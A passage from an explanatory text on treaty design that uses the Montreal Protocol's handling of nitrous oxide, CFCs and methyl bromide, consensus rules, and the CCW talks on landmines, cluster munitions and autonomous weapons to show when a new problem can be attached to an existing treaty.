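Nitrous oxide emissions from farmland differ from field to field and over time, and nobody can measure them across a whole country. Kanter and colleagues therefore propose that the parties limit fertiliser consumption, since governments have good data on fertiliser production and use. The parties would then estimate emissions with computer models and emission factors, which are standard ratios of gas released to nitrogen applied.

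Counting synthetic fertiliser is the closest anyone could come to copying the HFC rules on a farm, since factories make it and traders ship it across borders. But the amount used does not closely track the harm. On average, about half the nitrogen that farmers apply escapes into the environment, mainly because they supply it when or where crops can't use it. Suppose two farms each apply 100 tonnes of nitrogen, and careful timing keeps one farm's losses to 30 tonnes while the other loses 70. Their fertiliser records would be identical, so a limit on fertiliser would restrict both equally and give the first no credit for its care. Kanter and colleagues acknowledge that a measure linking fertiliser use to emissions on local scales is still a research goal.

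A fertiliser limit would also miss manure, much of which never passes through a factory or a customs post. The limit could push some farmers to use more manure.

Nitrous oxide emissions would also be harder to check independently. Scientists could use air measurements to detect the gap between reported and actual HFC-23 emissions because that gas has almost no natural source. More than half of the nitrous oxide entering the air is natural, and estimates of human emissions span a range of 2.7 million tonnes of nitrogen. A country could understate its farm emissions by a wide margin, and no one could prove it from air measurements.

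Penalties fit no better. Suspending a country's trade in fertiliser would put its harvest at risk, so few governments would believe such a threat or want to carry it out. Funding would also be short, because the Multilateral Fund is already stretched by its existing work and nitrous oxide comes from hundreds of millions of farms. The Protocol fits best on timing, because nitrous oxide lasts more than a century and needs schedules that run for decades, which the Protocol has.

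### Lesotho's request

Kanter and colleagues had suggested that the parties might begin by asking the Protocol's technology panel for a scoping report. In July 2026, Lesotho made and then withdrew nearly the same request, which also involved the science panel. Lesotho said it was not necessarily seeking a formal decision by the parties, and it hoped to bring the request back at a later meeting.

The objections that Bahrain and its supporters raised over farming and the choice of convention were mostly about fit. Russia proposed the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution instead, arguing that its first protocol already covers nitrous oxide. Russia seems to have confused the names. The convention's 1988 protocol controls *nitrogen oxides*, the exhaust gases nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, which are different substances from nitrous oxide.

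Switzerland responded to the point about farming that nitrous oxide also has industrial uses, which could fall under the Protocol. The European Union, the United Kingdom and South Africa joined Switzerland in welcoming future talks. The parties then closed the item "for the time being".

The Protocol's experts already study nitrous oxide, so the dispute was about more than research. In November 2025, its environmental effects panel presented work for the next major assessment that included projections of nitrous oxide emissions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 6 November 2025*, 2025). Lesotho's request would also have involved the technology panel, which usually advises on what parties can feasibly control, so states that oppose controls had reason to resist even this request.

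The parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 and adopted 22 decisions. The main outcomes the Ozone Secretariat reported concerned the Fund, HFC-23, a new destruction technology and the running of meetings and panels, but not nitrous oxide. According to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*, civil society groups issued a joint statement that listed rising nitrous oxide emissions among the threats to the Protocol's achievements and asked for action on them.

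### The factories that would fit

Nitric and adipic acid plants are a much better match for the ozone regime. Nitric acid goes mainly into fertiliser, and nitrous oxide forms in the first stage of making the acid, when manufacturers oxidise ammonia. Adipic acid goes mostly into synthetic fibres such as nylon, and the gas forms when nitric acid oxidises the raw material. A few dozen adipic acid plants and hundreds of nitric acid plants supply the world. The gas leaves through a stack, where the operator can measure it and destroy up to 98 per cent of it.

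The 2024 assessment found that the chemical industry could cut these emissions quickly and cheaply. In *We Call Nitrous Oxide Laughing Gas*, a post for the Natural Resources Defense Council, Kim and Hillbrand (2026) estimate that cutting industrial emissions could avoid the equivalent of more than 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by mid-century.

The Protocol has a model for a rule on acid plants. As of 2013, its parties had regulated only production and consumption, but the Kigali Amendment also requires them to destroy, as far as practicable, the HFC-23 that arises when factories make certain refrigerants. A rule for acid plants could copy this almost word for word. The parties already keep a list of approved destruction technologies and added one to it in November 2026.

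No government has fully explained why the parties have not attached even this part, but the record suggests several reasons. One is that a rule for factories would require the parties to list nitrous oxide as a controlled substance. States that depend on farming may fear that listing the gas, even for a narrow rule, will lead to controls on fertiliser. Lesotho's request did little to calm that fear, since it concerned the gas as a whole.

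The gain would also be small. Acid plants account for less than 4 per cent of emissions, so even a rule that worked perfectly would leave almost all of the ozone damage in place. Donors would probably pay for most of the work. Kanter and colleagues reported that most developed countries had installed the equipment or soon would, so the remaining plants are largely in countries that qualify for money from the Multilateral Fund. Donor governments that have just argued over the Fund's budget have little reason to offer more.

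Experience with HFC-23 gives them another reason to hesitate. The Protocol tracks factories' products well but their waste emissions much less well. Its limits do not cover the use of controlled chemicals as *feedstocks*, which factories use up in making other chemicals, and emissions from this use have been growing. In November 2026, the parties responded to the gap between reports and air measurements of HFC-23 by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis. They also failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, after Saudi Arabia and India insisted in July that such stations must not be used for enforcement. A rule for acid plants would need inspections or continuous readings from the stack, and the parties have been reluctant to demand either.

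In 1992 the parties added methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, to the Protocol, even though farmers used it to fumigate soil. Chemical companies make methyl bromide and sell it in containers, so governments could limit it at the factory and the border, as they later did with HFCs. This counts against the objection that farm politics explains all this better than control points do, because governments set on protecting farmers would have refused any rule that affected them. The Protocol's experts report that the world has phased out 62,000 tonnes. The remaining emissions come mainly from fumigating traded goods against pests, a use the parties exempted, and the amount in the air has stopped falling.

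Methyl bromide was never as important to farmers as nitrogen, so politics surely accounts for part of the difference in how the two were treated. But the parties did regulate a farm chemical when they could count it, and they added HFCs, which do not harm ozone but could be controlled by the same method. They have not found a way to count nitrous oxide from soil, and knowing that it depletes ozone does not help them do so. The acid plants show that a usable control point is not enough, since governments must also want the rule and pay for it. A government could test whether fear of controls on farming is the rest of the obstacle by proposing a protocol for acid plants alone that expressly excludes fertiliser and manure.

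## Checking for substitutes and counting the producers

How much governments want a rule depends partly on how it would affect the firms that have to obey it. Before negotiations begin, a government can check whether users can buy a substitute for the product the rule would limit, and how many firms make that product.

A *substitute*, meaning a product or practice that meets the same need without causing the guest problem, makes complying cheaper. It also gives the firms that sell it a reason to support the rule, because a limit on the old product creates customers for the new one. When only a few firms make a product, inspectors have fewer factories to visit and governments have fewer managers to persuade. But those firms will lobby harder against a rule they expect to hurt them, since each has a lot at stake and five companies can organise more easily than 500.

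### A worked example

Suppose a country uses 10,000 tonnes of a chemical a year at $2 a kilogram, and a treaty requires it to cut that use by 80 per cent. Users must then replace 8 million kilograms a year. They pay an extra $16 million a year if the substitute costs $4 a kilogram, and an extra $64 million if it costs $10. Suppose also that inspecting one producer costs $200,000 a year.

| Substitute's price per kg | Producers | Extra cost to users | Cost of inspection | Total per year |
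|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5 | $16 million | $1 million | $17 million |
| $4 | 500 | $16 million | $100 million | $116 million |
| $10 | 5 | $64 million | $1 million | $65 million |
| $10 | 500 | $64 million | $100 million | $164 million |

With these invented figures, a rule with an expensive substitute and five producers costs less than one with a cheap substitute and 500.

The same figures show who would lobby. If producers earn 20 cents a kilogram on the old chemical, the cut costs them $1.6 million a year in profit. Each firm loses $320,000 if there are five firms, but only $3,200 if there are 500. If the five firms also make the $10 substitute and earn $1 a kilogram on it, they make $8 million a year from it. Their net gain is $6.4 million a year, so they have reason to lobby for the rule.

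Users may hardly notice even the higher price, because a $500 refrigerator that holds 200 grams of the chemical would cost only $1.60 more to fill.

### How DuPont changed its position on CFCs

In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The paper counts fewer than half a dozen major producers. Including smaller ones raises the number somewhat. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that thirteen CFC makers from around the world founded the industry's joint programmes for testing substitutes, and that seventeen belonged by the mid-1990s.

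DuPont at first fought regulation. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, American consumers turned away from aerosol sprays and the government then restricted them. The lost sales left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s. It found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. The company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely.

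In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists began to model the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

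In 1980, after the US National Academy of Sciences predicted 16 per cent ozone depletion, DuPont helped organise a lobby against further regulation. Its executives later said they had changed position because of the science. The discovery of actual damage explains some of the change, and money probably explains much of the rest. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Making them also required research and investment that small competitors could not match. DuPont expected strict American regulation in any case, and it preferred a treaty that would also bind its European rivals.

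CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company risked little by giving them up. Expiring patents are a less convincing explanation for its decision, because *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s.

Firms that gain from one rule may oppose the next. DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem had invested in HCFCs as replacements, and in 1992 they helped win permission for the continued use of HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* describes how DuPont later supported a phase-out of HFCs, and quotes a DuPont manager who explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". A producer's support for a treaty may therefore depend on where its products are in that cycle.

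### Did substitutes or regulation come first?

On one reading of this history, substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that American manufacturers had already begun to move to safer chemicals and that the treaty served their interests. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, supports this reading with patents. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a way of making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after governments signed the Protocol in 1987.

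The economist Scott Barrett's models of environmental treaties predict that states reach agreement only when cooperation costs them little. This also suggests that the Protocol required little more than states would have done anyway.

Firms may instead have developed the substitutes because they expected regulation. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the Protocol had pushed industry to do what had seemed impossible two years earlier.

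The history of HFC-134a favours the second reading. DuPont knew how to make the chemical by 1980 but did not sell it on a commercial scale for the rest of the decade. In 1988 the industry expected large-scale production no earlier than 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the missing element was a market for a more expensive product, which only governments could create.

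However, Falkner dates the revival of DuPont's research programme to 1986, when the company already expected limits of some kind. Governments signed the Protocol a year later, so the treaty itself did not restart the research.

The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023) tested the two readings in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes. She compared these counts with those for toxic air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and roughly constant before 1987. Afterwards they rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles rose by about 500 per cent. A different method, which weights the pollutants to resemble the substitutes as closely as possible, gave increases of about 135 and 180 per cent,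 so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

Dugoua also looked for signs that firms had finished substitutes early and kept them secret. Such firms would have had reason to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market, causing a sudden jump in patents, but she found a gradual rise. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the rise well either, because patents rose about as much for substitutes not used in consumer appliances.

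Her results are strong evidence against a hidden breakthrough, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the research. The increase in patents became statistically significant only in 1989. By then scientists had linked CFCs to the ozone hole and DuPont had announced that it would stop making them, so we can't fully separate the treaty's effect from the effects of those two events using the patent counts.

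Both readings are partly right. The main candidate substitutes existed before the treaty, but firms developed them for sale only once they expected limits. That development then made stricter limits easier to accept. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs by half, in 1990 to end them by 2000, and in 1992 to end most of them by 1996. Dugoua argues that a modest but binding first step can make later steps cheaper in this way, which reconciles her findings with Barrett's models.

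Firms must believe that the rule will hold. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, so a firm could not count on escaping the limits by moving production abroad. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) presents the Kyoto Protocol as a contrasting case. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its Kyoto target, and its government had given up on meeting it. The treaty gave a company that saw this little reason to invest in cleaner technology.

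A government can attach a new problem to an existing treaty before a substitute is ready if there are credible candidates, firms able to develop them, and a schedule that gives those firms time. Hoping that regulation will lead to an invention is a much weaker basis than the one for CFCs, whose makers already knew which kinds of molecule to try.

### Methyl bromide without a single replacement

The fumigant methyl bromide also came from factories, but no single product could replace it. The Federal Register (2006) notice of American exemptions lists growers of vegetables, fruit and seedlings, and owners of grain mills, among the users. Their alternatives included other fumigants, plastic films that hold a smaller dose in the soil, and changes in farming practice. Whether an alternative worked depended on the crop, the soil and which pesticides national law allowed.

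This changed who stood to gain. A CFC maker could hope to sell its customers a more profitable refrigerant, but a methyl bromide maker had no comparable product for the whole market. Users also had more to lose. If switching to an alternative reduces a strawberry grower's $50,000 harvest by 10 per cent, the grower loses $5,000, however little the alternative costs.

Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation of traded goods. But governments could request *critical-use exemptions* where users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. For 2005 they submitted more than 140 requests totalling 18,700 tonnes, and the parties approved about 86 per cent of that amount. The figures below come mainly from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation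 of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year | Tonnes exempted | Year | Tonnes exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 16,050 | 2015 | 745 |
| 2006 | about 13,410 | 2016 | 658 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2017 | 290 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2018 | 244 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2020 | 83 |
| 2010 | 3,572 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 2023 | 53 |
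| 2013 | 611 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2014 | 484 | 2025 | 2.85 |

The increase in 2015 came when the deadline for developing countries arrived and they too began to need exemptions. The last 2.85 tonnes were for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. In the decision that approved them, published by UNEP, the parties noted Canada's commitment not to ask for an exemption for 2026.

The tonnages are an imperfect measure of how much users needed the chemical. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that developed countries had won their exemptions by arguing that no economically viable substitute existed. That test leaves room for lobbying, because an alternative can kill the pests but be too expensive. The panel warns that a fall in exemptions does not prove that growers changed their methods, because some could use stocks from before the deadline. It estimates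 that unreported stocks may still amount to about 1,000 tonnes.

Still, exemptions fell by more than 99.9 per cent in twenty years, so the lack of an immediate replacement delayed the phase-out but did not prevent it. The exempt fumigation of traded goods now accounts for far more use than these exemptions. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), 39 countries used about 8,000 tonnes for it in 2024.

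### What to ask about a new problem

A product may have a substitute for some uses and not others, and its makers may not be the best people to ask. In the late 1980s chemical companies warned that CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, would be especially hard to replace. Electronics firms found other ways to clean the boards, or redesigned production so that the boards needed no cleaning. A search limited to similar chemicals would have missed these solutions. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

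A patent on a substitute gives its holder a reason to support the rule, but it can make other countries pay more or wait longer for the substitute. Before the Kigali Amendment, the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (2015) discussed when patents on HFC replacements would expire. It also recommended that the Multilateral Fund look for ways around application patents, which cover particular uses of a chemical.

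An alternative that chemical companies don't control can weaken their hold on the market. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German firm to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of CFCs or HFCs. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, so a good substitute may also need a change in national law.

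A switch to substitutes can hurt the customers of the firms that gain from it. When DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars still needed them for air conditioning. The US government asked the company to continue for another year. Among manufacturers, the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, because they could not compete in the market for substitutes. A negotiator should identify such groups while there is still time to offer them a longer schedule or money.

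**Can new producers enter?** A market with five producers today may have fifty in ten years if the technology is simple and demand remains. Production can also move to existing rivals elsewhere. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US firms lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global CFC market because of American restrictions on aerosols, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. A limit that covers only today's main producers could therefore shift production without reducing it much.

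The number of states that report exports under the Montreal Protocol rose from 32 in 2016 to 52 in 2024, partly because HFCs were added. An exporter is not necessarily a producer, but 167 states reported imports in 2024, so checking supply at its source still involves far fewer countries than checking every importer.

Even when there are few producers and inspectors know where every factory is, they must still find out where the output goes. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) points out that developing countries have reported producing more HCFCs than they consumed in every year since 2014. The campaign group puts the total excess at 19,976 tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone, which is more than one and a half times those countries' latest annual consumption. Exports to developed countries could explain some of it,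 but developed countries were supposed to have ended nearly all HCFC use by 2020.

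## Checking who belongs to the host and how it decides

A treaty rule binds only the states that accept it, so a negotiator should start by checking whether the producing countries belong to the host. The states that suffer from the problem, or want to solve it for other reasons, should belong too, because they draft proposals, pay for the work and keep the subject on the agenda. The negotiator also needs to know whether a single member can block a decision.

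If a treaty includes every producer and its parties decide by consensus, every producer has a veto. A treaty without the producers may adopt strong rules quickly, but those rules will restrict almost nobody who causes the problem. The Stockholm Convention was weak on both membership and procedure as a host for mercury, because the United States had not ratified it and any party could have prevented talks from opening. The Montreal Protocol was much better placed to take on HFCs, because nearly every state belongs to it and its parties may adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. In practice they have relied on consensus, but a government that objects alone knows that the others could vote.

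### How a consensus rule limits ambition

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described an effect of consensus that he called the law of the least ambitious programme. If every significant party must agree to a measure, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will adopt nothing stronger than the least enthusiastic of them accepts.

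Suppose five states are negotiating a cut in fishing, and the largest cuts they would accept are 50, 40, 40, 30 and 5 per cent. Under a consensus rule they can agree on 5 per cent at most. If three votes were enough, they could adopt 40 per cent.

Underdal's two conditions do not always hold. A reluctant state may accept more if the others offer it something on another subject, because it no longer judges the measure on its merits alone. If the others can act without that state, they don't need its agreement. Consensus also differs slightly from a unanimous vote, since a text passes when nobody formally objects. A government with mild doubts may stay silent rather than be the only one to object, so the result can be somewhat stronger than that government wanted.

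The number of parties matters too. Suppose a treaty has 128 parties, and each accepts a proposal with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent. A three-quarters rule would need only 96 acceptances.

| Chance that each party accepts | Chance that all 128 accept | Chance that at least 96 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | almost 100% |
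| 95% | 0.14% | almost 100% |
| 80% | less than one in a trillion | 93% |
| 70% | practically zero | 13% |

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because governments follow their allies and regional groups, and a small state with doubts is more likely to object once a large one has. Suppose instead that 120 parties are certain to accept and that eight military powers are each 70 per cent likely to. If the eight decide separately, the chance that they all accept is about 6 per cent. If they always act together, the chance is 70 per cent. If one government has already decided to refuse, the chance is zero, whatever the other 127 think. A negotiator will therefore learn more by finding out which few governments might object, and why, than by counting members.

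Some regimes require a three-quarters majority, as the International Whaling Commission does when it changes its binding rules on whaling. A majority vote on a new protocol would keep the outvoted governments from blocking the text, but they could still decline to join.

### A convention built to take on new weapons

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The main treaty is mostly procedural. The restrictions are in protocols on particular weapons, so the parties can cover a new weapon by adding a protocol. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the CCW has 128 parties and that any one of them can block an agreement. The parties include the United States, Russia, China, India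 and Israel.

The convention has produced new law in this way. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. In 2003 they agreed on a protocol for clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Neither protocol required a major power to give up a weapon it relied on, but addressing any of the next three guest problems could have.

### Landmines

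The convention's original protocol on mines did not apply to civil wars, where mines did much of their harm. In 1995 the parties met in Vienna to strengthen the protocol but failed to agree. In May 1996 they adopted a revised version, which covered civil wars and required anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy or disable themselves after a time. States could delay complying with the main technical requirements for nine years, as Russia and China had wanted.

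By then about 40 governments wanted to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. In October 1996 Canada invited them to negotiate a ban among themselves and return to Ottawa to sign it by the end of 1997. They held the final talks in Oslo that September, under rules that let two-thirds of the participants adopt a text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that defend South Korea. The others refused, and the United States announced it would not sign.

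In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa treaty. Fewer than 60 had belonged to the weapons convention when its parties revised the mines protocol, so leaving the host brought in many more states, but it lost the most powerful ones. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Ottawa treaty, though all six are parties to the weaker 1996 protocol.

Parties to the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Supporters also point to the ban's influence on states outside it, such as the United States, which laid almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. That influence has limits, since in 2024 the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, a party to the ban. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw from the treaty because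 of the threat from Russia, which is not a party. The absence of a major power can therefore lead existing members to leave a treaty.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill people years later. In November 2006 the convention's parties declined to negotiate a binding rule on these weapons, and Norway started talks outside the convention. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin, and governments began to sign it in Oslo that December. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out.

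Talks inside the convention continued. In November 2011 its parties considered a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones if they met certain technical standards. States could have delayed some restrictions for up to 12 years. The United States supported the draft, which would have taken a large part of its stock out of use. About 50 states objected, most of them supporters of the Oslo treaty, and the negotiations ended without a protocol.

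The states that stopped the draft were among those that wanted the strictest rule. They already had a treaty that banned the weapons, and they preferred no protocol to a weaker one that they feared would make using the weapons acceptable again. The least willing party in Underdal's sense can thus be a government that finds a proposal too weak, if it has a better alternative.

Their refusal left the military powers with no specific rule on cluster munitions, although they at least have the 1996 protocol on mines. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. The failed protocol might not have prevented this, because it had long delays and each state would still have had to ratify it.

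### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapons system, or "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces work on these systems under the weapons convention to three expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where they have discussed the subject since.

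By 2021 a majority of the 125 countries then party to the convention wanted curbs on these weapons, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. Russia, the United States and others opposed talks on a binding rule, and the parties merely told the experts to continue. Two years later they gave the group the more definite task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that opposed one.

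**The text of September 2026.** The experts met for 30 days over three years. They reached consensus on the last evening, 4 September 2026, after their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock so the meeting could run past its deadline. They had agreed how to characterise the weapons, a question that had long divided them. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. In September the chair put on record that the test is what a system can do. The group had declined to base the test on the system's intended purpose, which would have let a government exempt a weapon by declaring that it meant people to control it.

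The text also affirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons, and that complying with those laws requires human control and judgment. It covers ways to reduce risks and hold people accountable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the group made concessions to get this text, as Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final version doesn't mention the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system's behaviour is predictable and explainable. Its scope shrank from international law as a whole to the laws of war.

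Some governments also qualified their consent. A United Nations transcript of the experts' last day records that Turkey would join the consensus if the text created no new legal obligations. Turkey added that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Austria wanted the parties to turn the text into a protocol. Governments can therefore agree on a text while disagreeing completely about its purpose.

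The decision passed to the convention's Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years. Before it opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

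The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the experts two more years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that in 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties chose the weaker "elaborate".

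Reports agree that Russia and the United States opposed a binding mandate, but some distinguish between their roles. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, says Russia used delaying tactics from the first day, while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. It also lists Turkey, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, and China among those open to a protocol. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent. If the Guardian's list is right, persuading Russia and the United States would not have been enough.

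In 2021 Germany's new government promised to work for a binding international ban, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), but the Guardian's coverage describes Germany as one of the countries now developing weapons that use AI. This is only one report, but it suggests a risk in waiting for the last objector to agree, because more states may acquire an interest in the weapon in the meantime.

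### Would a different rule have changed the result?

Under a three-quarters rule, opening negotiations in November would have required support from 96 parties. The campaign counted 98 supporters, but some may not have been parties to the convention. In September, 6 of the 76 states that favoured negotiations were not parties. If the proportion was the same in November, about 90 parties were in favour, just short of the 96 but more than the 86 needed under a two-thirds rule.

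The convention has one majority rule, in Article 8. Any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 parties. At least 70 favoured negotiations in September, so supporters may have had the majority they needed for this route before the conference began. Panama suggested exploring it at the preparatory meeting that month.

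A majority could open the talks in this way but might not be able to finish them. Under Article 8, such a conference adopts a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus. Russia or the United States could therefore argue that they can still block the final text. Supporters would at least gain a forum for negotiating, and an objector would have to reject an actual treaty rather than a proposal to discuss one.

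Membership also limits what the convention can do. The convention includes the main producers of autonomous weapons, but it is much weaker at representing everyone with an interest in limiting them. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, and at least 35 of them cannot have been parties to the convention. Such states have no vote on the convention's decisions and may be excluded from its meetings. In November, the conference shut several non-members out of negotiations, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest. Three years earlier, a Russian objection to observers had forced the parties to hold their whole annual meeting informally, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* describes.

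### Staying inside or leaving

Twelve years of discussion under the convention have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons, while states that negotiated outside it on mines and cluster munitions agreed each ban within about two years. The argument for staying is that the countries with the armies most likely to fight large wars have not joined those bans. In 2021 diplomats said a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use if the dozens of countries adopting it did not make such weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes the preparatory meeting in September 2026, where India and South Korea said they valued the convention because it brings the major powers together and warned against competing sets of rules.

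Some states that defend the convention as a forum don't want it to produce a binding rule. Russia called the convention the best possible platform and said that moving the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive. It also saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted each state to decide how people control its weapons. A government with these aims has good reason to prefer a forum where it holds a veto. But South Africa and Switzerland also defended the convention, and both wanted negotiations, so support for the forum is not always a way of avoiding a rule.

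A binding rule also faces a substantive objection. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the United States said in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what those laws require and promote responsible behaviour. In September 2026 it said that the experts needed more time on questions such as when a modified system requires a new legal review. It also suggested subgroups for technical work and voluntary exchanges of national practice. These would be useful even without a treaty, but they would leave each government free to judge its own compliance.

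Campaigners reply that the objectors have used the consensus rule to block progress while the weapons spread. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a protocol within a year, arguing that the experts had already identified its elements. Stop Killer Robots thinks starting negotiations matters more than the choice of forum, and wants willing states to go ahead if others refuse. Those states could set a standard first and then press the rest to follow, as the Ottawa parties did.

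Autonomous weapons may be less open to that kind of pressure than mines. Anyone who finds a mine can see what it is and often who made it, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a person steers. The difference may lie in software that runs only during the last few hundred metres of flight. Public evidence doesn't always show how much a person was involved in an attack, so a government could break the standard and deny it. This weakens the case for an outside treaty, though it would also make a protocol inside the convention hard to enforce.

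States can switch routes later. On mines they first adopted a modest rule that the major powers accepted, and then a ban that went much further. On cluster munitions they adopted the ban first, and many of its supporters then blocked the modest rule. Two cases can't establish that the order caused the difference, but they give supporters of a treaty a reason to wait and see whether the experts can produce even a limited binding protocol by 2028. Waiting gives armies two more years to buy and use the weapons. If the experts recommend a non-binding text in 2028, that reason for waiting will largely disappear, and supporters could take the agreed characterisation of the weapons to their own conference or to the General Assembly.

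## Trading one issue for another to win consent

Issue linkage can get around Underdal's limit on what a consensus can achieve. Suppose two states are negotiating on two issues, and either can veto any agreement.

| Agreement | State A | State B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue one alone | +5 | −2 | B blocks it |
| Issue two alone | −2 | +5 | A blocks it |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | Both accept |

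A package deal works because each state concedes the issue it cares less about. *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies* (McKibben 2008) calls this an offsetting distributional pattern.

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) used the economic theory of exchange to explain such packages. They also observed that most of the well-publicised linkages of their time looked like attempts by strong countries to extend their power from one area to another. If A threatens to take away something worth 4 to B unless B accepts issue one, B will consent and lose 2 to avoid losing 4. This kind of linkage wins B's consent but leaves B worse off than before the talks.

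### How the bargain breaks

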